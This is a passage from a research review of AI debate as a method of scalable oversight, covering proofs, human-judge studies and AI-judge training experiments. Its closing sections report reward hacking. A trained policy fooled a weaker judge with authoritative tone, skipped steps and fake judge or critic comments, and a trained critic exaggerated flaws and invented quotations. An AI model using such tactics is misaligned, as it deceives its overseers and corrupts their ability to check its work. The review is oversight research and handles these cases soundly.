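These are bits in a formal circuit, so the result does not mean a judge could settle a legal dispute by reading 23 words. The judge must also know how the circuit is wired and accept that it represents the real question. If Alice's circuit correctly answers the wrong question, Bob has no faulty gate to point to.

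### Honest debaters with limited time

Both theorems give the debaters unlimited computing power. Without it, an honest debater could be right and still lack the time to defend the answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions of cross-examination that address this. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, not much more than solving the problem takes, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited time. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the task. To train a model that drafts contracts, people would judge a small, fixed number of sentences from each contract, whether it had ten pages or a thousand.

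The paper also covers judgements that vary from person to person. In one example, an AI reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. When Alice leaves one out, she also estimates the chance that a person would call the study flawed, say 75%. If Bob challenges that decision, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

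The number of ratings needed does not depend on how long the review is, but it can still be very large. It depends on K, which measures how much the final answer changes when people's judgements shift slightly. Even when K is 1, meaning the answer shifts no more than the judgements do, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

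A more basic limitation is that Alice must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, given enough time. For a large program, this could mean documenting how and why every piece of code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may be able to do a computation in a short form that AIs understand, while the version a person could judge is too long to produce.

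### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In recursive debate, the debaters don't have to write everything out. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims, Bob disputes one, Alice splits that one, and they continue until a person can judge what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the kind of pull request the engineer in the first section had to review. The AI reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a call to a software library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version. The engineer can look up the version number without having read the three thousand lines.

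This works if the reviewer knows where the flaw is. Barnes and Christiano ran debates with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem. They had no solution for it and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

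The standard example uses a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that such a number is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the possible divisors up to its square root into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that one of the four claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice splits the chosen range into four again. After ten rounds of guessing, the chance that his chosen range contains a factor is about one in a million.

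In this case it is easier to lie than to refute the lie. The PSPACE theorem still holds, but only because Bob has unlimited computing power there and could find the factor. The judge cannot solve the problem by ruling against Alice whenever Bob says there must be a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still splits the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. She gains the size of the error if she gets the direction right and loses that amount if she doesn't. They debate the part she picked in the next round, and in the last round a person judges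 a claim directly. Alice can also gain if Bob's estimates for the parts don't match his earlier estimate for the whole.

In the example of the large number, Bob gives each of Alice's four claims a 75% chance of being true. Suppose a judge could settle the claim that she picks straight away. She can't tell which claim is false either, so there is a 75% chance that her pick is true. If she says that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.25 when the claim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. On average she gains

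0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Saying "too high" gains her nothing on average either. Alice also earns a reward at the start for agreeing with Bob's estimate of the original claim, but Bob has run the fast test and gives that claim almost no chance of being true. She can no longer profit from hiding a flaw from Bob if she can't find it herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob who comes out ahead on average, using effort comparable to hers. The comparison assumes that Alice splits each claim into only a few parts. For q parts, the bound on Bob's effort includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, which is about 16,000 for four parts and more than ten billion for ten. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to train this Bob, because it uses the true answers to construct him.

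A dishonest Bob could use the same uncertainty against a true argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on 100 parts that must all be true. Bob says that exactly one of them is false but that he doesn't know which. He can then give every part a 99% chance of being true and still call the whole claim false. Alice can't show that any single estimate is off by more than one percentage point.

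The theorem therefore requires that Alice's argument be stable. Let each part have at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument has stability ρ (the Greek letter rho) if the conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means that small doubts about the parts remain small doubts about the whole:

| Argument | ρ |
|---|---|
| Most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them say so | 4 |
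| Most papers support a claim, and 50 out of 99 say so | 50 |
| A conclusion needs all 100 of its steps to be true | 100 |

A high ρ makes the debate take a lot of work, and when ρ equals the number of parts, the method has no advantage over searching all of them. This is a problem for long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs, where one wrong step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving those to software that checks proofs. The editor from the last section has a similar problem. Her summary is accurate only if its account of all sixteen parts of the novel is accurate, so each time she splits the novel in two, ρ is 2. Over four splits, this multiplies to 16, so the debate has no advantage over reading all sixteen parts, which she wanted to avoid.

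Alice loses if she can find only unstable arguments for a true claim. The protocol may therefore reject correct answers, but an honest Bob can still beat a false argument that is unstable. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which introduced an error into its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that honesty is the better strategy on average over many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that covers the same problems and works for each question separately. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one part to examine. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her conclusion, when fewer than half do. She must then have misdescribed at least a sixth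 of all the papers. If Bob picks at random from the papers she cites in support, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she misdescribed.

With three levels of such claims, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom in each debate. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once, with a person judging one small claim in each debate. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 claims.

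Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A stronger result would need an assumption about how people judge.

### What if the judge makes mistakes?

In nearly all of this theory, a step is correct if a person would say it is, so the person cannot be wrong. The caffeine example lets raters disagree, but it doesn't account for a mistake that most of them share. If 75% of raters think a sound study is flawed, Alice wins by predicting 75%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that human judgement is fallible, and left open whether their results could cover a judge who answers some questions incorrectly.

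Irving and colleagues had already described two ways a judge might fail. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, so Bob may be unable to talk the judge out of a false belief. The judge may also not understand the disputed step. In one of their examples, the debaters narrow a mathematical proof of several thousand pages to a single inference. The judge has never heard of a "free functor" or a "forgetful functor", but can still follow the logic that if there is only one forgetful functor, and it has only one free functor as its partner, then there is only one free functor. Irving and colleagues expected this to make readers uneasy, and regarded whether people could judge such debates as an empirical question. Later researchers have tested debate with human judges.

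Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, include the judge's mistakes in the mathematics. In their model there is no second AI. One AI makes a claim, and a person questions it and checks the answers. Two numbers describe each round:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly.

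In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets the false claim through. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough passes. Multiplying together the highest probability that a false claim passes each check gives an upper limit on the chance of accepting it, whatever the AI says. For a true claim, multiplying together the values of c, the lowest probability that an adequate answer passes each check, gives a lower limit on the chance of acceptance, provided that the AI always answers adequately. Each extra check therefore protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail, so a review can have too few checks to be safe or too many to be useful.

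Their example is a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. An AI claims that the schedule meets all of them. In each round, the organiser picks one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If exactly one requirement fails, a correct check misses the problem 99% of the time, so q is 0.99. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim at or below 5%, the formulas give:

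| Checks the organiser carries out correctly | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a sound schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 100% |
| 99.9% | 299 | 74% |
| 99% | 302 | 5% |
| 90% | 332 | almost 0% |

The last column is a worst case, because a careless check may still pass a sound schedule. Random checking is also a poor method here. An organiser who gets 90% of checks right could go through the whole list twice, in 200 checks, and would miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. An honest debater who knew about the conflict would reduce the work to one check, but if the organiser got that check wrong, the debate would end with the wrong verdict.

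Splitting a task can also make up for human error. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two large tables of numbers. The target is to accept a wrong result at most 5% of the time and reject a correct one at most 10% of the time. They assume that someone who redoes the whole calculation gets it right 93.8% of the time, and so may accept a wrong result up to 6.2% of the time. With the same total effort, five simpler random checks lower that limit to 3.3% and reject a correct result at most 8.9% of the time. These reliability figures are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues have not tested the method on people.

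The guarantee holds only if there is a value of c that applies in every round, including after hundreds of passed checks and when the AI gives accurate answers in a form that is hard to check. Complacency would break this condition. If the organiser in the last row of the table carried out only half of the checks correctly, the upper limit on the chance of accepting a faulty schedule after 332 passes would rise from 5% to about 19%. The record would show 332 passes and no failures in either case.

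### What else does the judge learn?

A judge can also reach the right verdict but come away with another belief that nobody checked. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives an example in which two AIs debate whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater chooses evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The opponent has no reason to object, because the debate is not about the cause.

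Holland and colleagues prove that this can happen in the 2023 protocol for judgements that vary between people. Alice must report a probability at each step, and the rules tolerate small errors. She can shift each report slightly up or down, depending on what she wants to convey, and still win almost as often. The information the judge gains grows in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until there is nothing left to reveal.

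In the protocol, the leak would be slow. When K is 1, their theorem shows no harm to Alice's chances only for shifts of up to about 0.04 percentage points, and the formula suggests that shifts of this size would take millions of steps to reveal much. In a debate in ordinary language, however, one well-chosen piece of evidence about the bridge could be enough. The theorem does not measure that kind of influence, and Holland and colleagues did not test it on people.

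They propose letting Bob challenge either a single report or the average of Alice's errors over a window of recent steps. A consistent bias stands out more in an average, so a window of 100 steps can reveal shifts about ten times smaller than a check of one step can. The remedy works only against this strategy of consistent shifts. The judge must also examine the entire window, which loses some of the time that cross-examination saved.

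## Do people judge better after AIs debate in front of them?

The theorems about debate show that a judge has to check very little, as long as she checks it correctly. To test whether people can check correctly, researchers use questions whose answers they already know. They give a judge one right answer and one wrong one, so guessing would score 50%, and measure how often she picks the right one with and without a debate.

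### Judges with little time to read

In the earliest of these experiments, people wrote the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to read stories of about 5,000 words, mostly science fiction, and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts. Adding the arguments did not improve their results further, and a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

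The two arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of replies in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They gave 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, up to five minutes for each judgement and let them abstain. Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% with the arguments and replies, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% with only the excerpts. When the scoring made it better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the error rates were 13.3% and 13.7% respectively. None of these differences was significant.

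These judges could search the story themselves, which may have been a better use of a few minutes than reading two people's arguments about it. Later researchers did not give judges access to the story.

### Judges who cannot see the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection, but only the debaters could read the story. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debating team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story, and software marked the genuine quotes. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

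The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears and questions only one expert, who defends one of the two answers. They assigned the answer at random, so the consultant argued for the wrong one half the time. Consultants had twice as much space per turn as each debater, which kept the total amount of argument equal.

Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy months into the project and some of the participants changed during it.

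When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already used, and judges gave it low ratings for responding to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

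Michael and colleagues also asked judges how sure they were. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Answering "50%" at the start and stopping there scores −1, while being 95% sure of the wrong answer scores below −4. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, the consultancy average would be slightly below −1. Consultancy judges chose the right answer 74% of the time, but their confident mistakes lowered their scores so much that they would have done better by always answering "50%" at the start.

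Judges still had to pay attention during debates. In 38% of the debates they got wrong, they missed a clear argument by the honest debater, and in 25% they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, which happened in 52% of the mistakes.

AI debaters soon improved. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to pick the most persuasive one. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how well they explained their verdicts and how often they agreed with one another. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges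 who could question the debaters did no better than those who read a finished transcript. When judges read finished debates, they were at least 75% sure of 65% of their verdicts, and those verdicts were right 94% of the time.

Training AIs to win debates will make them more persuasive, which could make judges more or less accurate. In Khan and colleagues' tests with an AI judge, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out a weakness in the second finding: the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

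### Judges who already hold a view

Judges have little reason to be biased about invented stories. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges began 91% of debates with confidence between 45% and 55%. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. From 650 candidates, they selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on the disease and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific articles.

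OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite relevant sources. As before, the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating, had three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind, averaging about 11 minutes.

| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a consultancy |
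|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The ten-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy is significant for the whole group, as is the difference of about 15 points for judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges, the difference is 4.7 points and not significant (p = 0.2), although the caption of the paper's main chart labels it as significant. The experiment also does not establish that debate helps one group more than the other (p = 0.13).

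Consultants who argued for a wrong answer often talked judges out of the right one. In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49.3% of these judges still had the right answer at the end, and among those with mainstream views, only 39.5% did. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 8.6% of all their debates, compared with 22.9% of all their consultancies.

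Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score to measure calibration, or how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a judge states and the actual outcome, so lower is better, and always saying "50%" scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than 0.25, and 0.335 after consultancies. As in the experiment with hidden stories, people who had listened to a single expert would have scored better by always saying "50%". Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they said they were more than 80% sure.

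### Does debate need hidden evidence?

Judges in the story experiments improved partly because debaters showed them the important passages of stories they had not read. Without those passages, they could do little but guess. Parrish and colleagues had already found that well-chosen excerpts help even without arguments. Seeing the passages may account for much of the rise in accuracy from 60% to 88% in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. They acknowledge that their results apply only where debaters can offer evidence the judge can trust. Without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to notice.

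Access to quotes does not explain why debate beat consultancy, however, because the human consultants in Michael and colleagues' experiment quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters did together. The judge of a consultancy lacks the evidence for the other answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of the exchange between them by giving an AI judge two consultancies, one for each answer, in which neither consultant responds to the other. On hard questions the judge was right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. More than half of debate's advantage on these questions therefore came from hearing both sides.

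An overseer will often have to judge claims that no single text can settle. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on such claims, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The claims came from ten areas of science and technology that most people know little about. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and gave up. The debater with the false answer had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, although Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. No software checked the debaters' statements, and judges were told not to look anything up.

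Each person judged one claim before and after the exchange. Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. Confidence rose less among those who read a debate, from 58% to 68%.

The experiment shows that debate can help people even without a hidden text or verified quotes, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The debate group happened to start below chance, which left it more room to improve, and a final gap of nine points between groups of this size could easily be luck. Judges who began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never worked, improved from 20.0% to 44.4% correct, so most were still wrong after the debate. The results also exclude people who failed an attention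 check or finished too quickly, so they only describe judges who were paying at least some attention.

Carro and colleagues also grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. In a separate condition, judges discussed the debate with one another, but this did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

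### Which answers does debate change?

A judge can gain from debate by correcting a wrong answer or by keeping a right one. The percentages that Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues report make it possible to count both:

| Experiment | Right at first, wrong at the end | Wrong at first, right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) |
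| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In both experiments, debate corrected wrong answers no more often than consultancy did. Debate did better because more judges who started with the right answer kept it. In a debate, one side always argues for the judge's initial answer, whereas a consultant who disagrees with the judge faces no opposition.

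The benefit of debate was largest for people who were unsure. In Rahman and colleagues' study, among judges who started with the right answer but were at most 40% confident in it, 11.8% abandoned it after a debate and 40.7% after a consultancy. Among people who were confidently wrong, debate corrected 33.3% and consultancy 41.9%, although this difference could be due to chance.

### Is a consultant who is wrong half the time a fair comparison?

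Consultancy leads judges to so many wrong answers partly because researchers make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half of the sessions. A real assistant chooses its own answer and is usually right. Open consultancy lets the consultant choose too, and it is much harder for debate to outperform.

The results of Rahman and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much harder. Their judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of the sessions in which the consultant argued for it, and in 37% of those in which the consultant argued against it. If the consultant is right with probability a, and judges react to it in the same way, their expected accuracy is

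0.84a + 0.37(1 − a).

This gives about 60% at a = 0.5, as in the experiment. It gives 70% at a = 0.7, the same as debate, and 79% at a = 0.9. A judge who accepted everything the a = 0.9 consultant said would be right 90% of the time. The calculation leaves out that people may trust an assistant more once they know it is usually right.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Their own experiments, which used simpler kinds of help than a full debate, did not produce such a result. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues did not test open consultancy, because its consultant also argued for an assigned answer. The claim that debate improves human judgement is therefore based on comparisons with an adviser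 that few people would choose to consult. A longer 2025 version of Recchia and colleagues' paper, *Confirmation bias*, mentions a proposal to judge protocols instead by how strongly they reward an AI for telling the truth rather than deceiving.

Researchers have good reasons to make the consultant argue for the wrong answer so often. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to persuade people whether or not it is right. Recchia and colleagues point out that it also gives researchers enough errors to study. Rahman and colleagues observed 230 sessions with a wrong consultant. If the consultant had been right 95% of the time, 448 sessions would have contained only about 22 wrong answers, too few to measure reliably how often judges catch them. A judge could also have scored 95% by accepting every answer.

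The two comparisons therefore measure different things. Comparing debate with assigned consultancy tests whether people can tell a good argument from a bad one, and debate does better on that test. The comparison with open consultancy tests whether a debate would improve on asking a capable AI and believing it. A protocol could do well on this second test even if judges missed most of the AI's rare mistakes. An experiment could measure both if it let the AI choose its answers, included many questions that the AI gets wrong, and reported judges' accuracy on those questions separately. Judges would need to keep believing that the AI was usually right, because people have no reason to become complacent about a consultant that is wrong half the time.

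## Does debate still work when the judge is a weaker AI and the debaters are trained to win?

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI model lets researchers run debates on far more questions, including many that the debaters get wrong when they choose their own answers. This setup is also closer to how developers would use debate in training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model scores the outputs that people would score in RLHF. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about experiments at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for people to judge quickly. They expect current AI systems to judge the next generation during training, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

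An AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a person. In these experiments it judges each case afresh, so a long run of correct answers can't make it less careful. It may also have much more knowledge than the people it replaces. Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after debates about science and technology, and they also tested AI judges on such claims. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Both models already judged most of the claims correctly before the debate, so they could gain less from it than people could. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve on their initial accuracy either, whether they voted or discussed the debate.

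### Debate or a direct answer?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine sets of two-choice questions, using about five million model calls. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones. When the researchers assigned which answer to argue for, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every set.

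They also compared debate with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article worked better still. When nothing was hidden, as in questions on mathematics and logic, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy after a debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
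| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

In open consultancy, the judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In the matching form of debate, one AI chose its answer and a second had to oppose it. With an opponent present, the judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected right ones slightly more often. When nothing was hidden, these effects roughly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same as in open consultancy.

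In training, accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for the wrong answer instead of only withholding a reward. Debate could therefore improve training without improving the judge's overall accuracy, if it led the judge to accept fewer wrong answers. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did not test this, because they only instructed models to debate and did not train them to win.

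### When does a critic help?

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used newer models and harder tasks. One AI wrote a program for a coding contest or answered a logic puzzle about coloured grids. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether that answer was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, the harder baseline for debate to beat.

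Their measure, macro-F1, penalises a judge that approves everything. It starts with two figures for each of the labels "right" and "wrong". Precision is the share of answers given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of answers deserving it that receive it. The F1 score for a label is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 82% for "right" and zero for "wrong", so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

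Debate raised macro-F1 for three of the five pairs of models:

| Debater and judge | Task | Tasks each could solve alone | Change in macro-F1, points | Judge did its own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
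| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions. With simpler ones, consultancy did better and debate's advantage shrank to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the criticism instead of repeating it. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself in a sample of correct verdicts. For gpt-oss-20B, this fell from 82% to 31%. The judge took the critic's disagreement as evidence and summarised it,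 much as an engineer might accept an AI reviewer's comment without opening the file.

Both conditions held for three pairs and failed for two, so the experiment can't show what would happen if only one held. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post updated in June 2026, instead describes a minimum level of ability that the judge needs. That fits the coding results, where only the strongest of the three judges benefited. But solve rates can't be compared across the two kinds of task. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the logic puzzles but still made good use of the critic.

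When debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. Their macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so they had caught up with the critic but not improved on it, like the human reviewers who worked with CriticGPT.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges reached the same verdict with or without later rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases, so asking for one independent critique would have worked about as well as a full debate, with less computation. But this critic was free to agree with the answer and had not been trained to win.

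### Training without a critic

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had tested training in 2024, but with assigned answers and a story that only the debaters could read. A model that will solve problems for people must also learn to find the right answer. In the paper behind the DeepMind blog post, which has the same title, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do this on competition mathematics. Each round of training had four steps:

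1. The policy, meaning the model in training, reasons privately and writes out a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. It is the same model with different instructions.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The policy's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. If six of the eight votes accept the answer, the policy gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

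The policy and the critic learned from these rewards, while the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed frozen. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, started slightly below that level and quickly passed it. The researchers also ran a baseline with no critic and a version that rewarded the policy for matching the true answers. Apart from that version, they used the true answers only to measure results.

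Without a critic, the policy learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It wrote authoritatively, skipped steps, and sometimes claimed the problem was flawed. It also inserted comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. These comments were in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%.

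Over the same period, the judge's written checks shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. They also became more superficial, repeating the policy's steps and accepting unjustified claims. The policy had learned to write in a way that made the judge check less. The judge itself was the same throughout, since training never changed it and it had no memory of earlier solutions.

Tricks like these may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. With fewer training problems, the policy that learned from true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the policy that learned from the judge was nearly as good at winning approval on new problems as on familiar ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that a judge may have the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem requires different mathematics.

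### Training with a critic

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and it continued to work through solutions step by step. The policy's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with true answers. The critic thus closed about 45% of the gap:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

Two percentage points is a small gain, but the policy also kept its accuracy as training continued. On tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training then.

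The results combine four runs with a critic and three without, and there was only one run with true answers. The runs with a critic also learned more slowly, because the researchers had cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. The slower learning might explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but it would not by itself explain the higher peak.

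A separate experiment weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The policy then fooled it faster, and a critic helped less than before. Letting the policy reply to the critique raised accuracy almost to the level that the normal judge reached with a critic alone. The normal judge did not benefit from these rebuttals. Rebuttals can therefore matter when the judge is weak and the critic is trained to win, even though they added nothing in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

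The researchers also instructed the policy to give wrong answers. Training led it to solve the problems again anyway, because right answers were easier to defend. The researchers describe this as a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that had only been told to.

### The critic can fool the judge too

In early runs without a word limit, the critic's responses grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. The policy's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton. The main experiment therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for going over. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think the judge will probably be fooled in debate training unless developers restrict the players in some way.

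Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. The researchers had told it to be an "honest broker" and to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended only on the policy losing. A critic with openly adversarial instructions ended up behaving the same way. When the judge was weaker, the critic also invented quotations from the solution.

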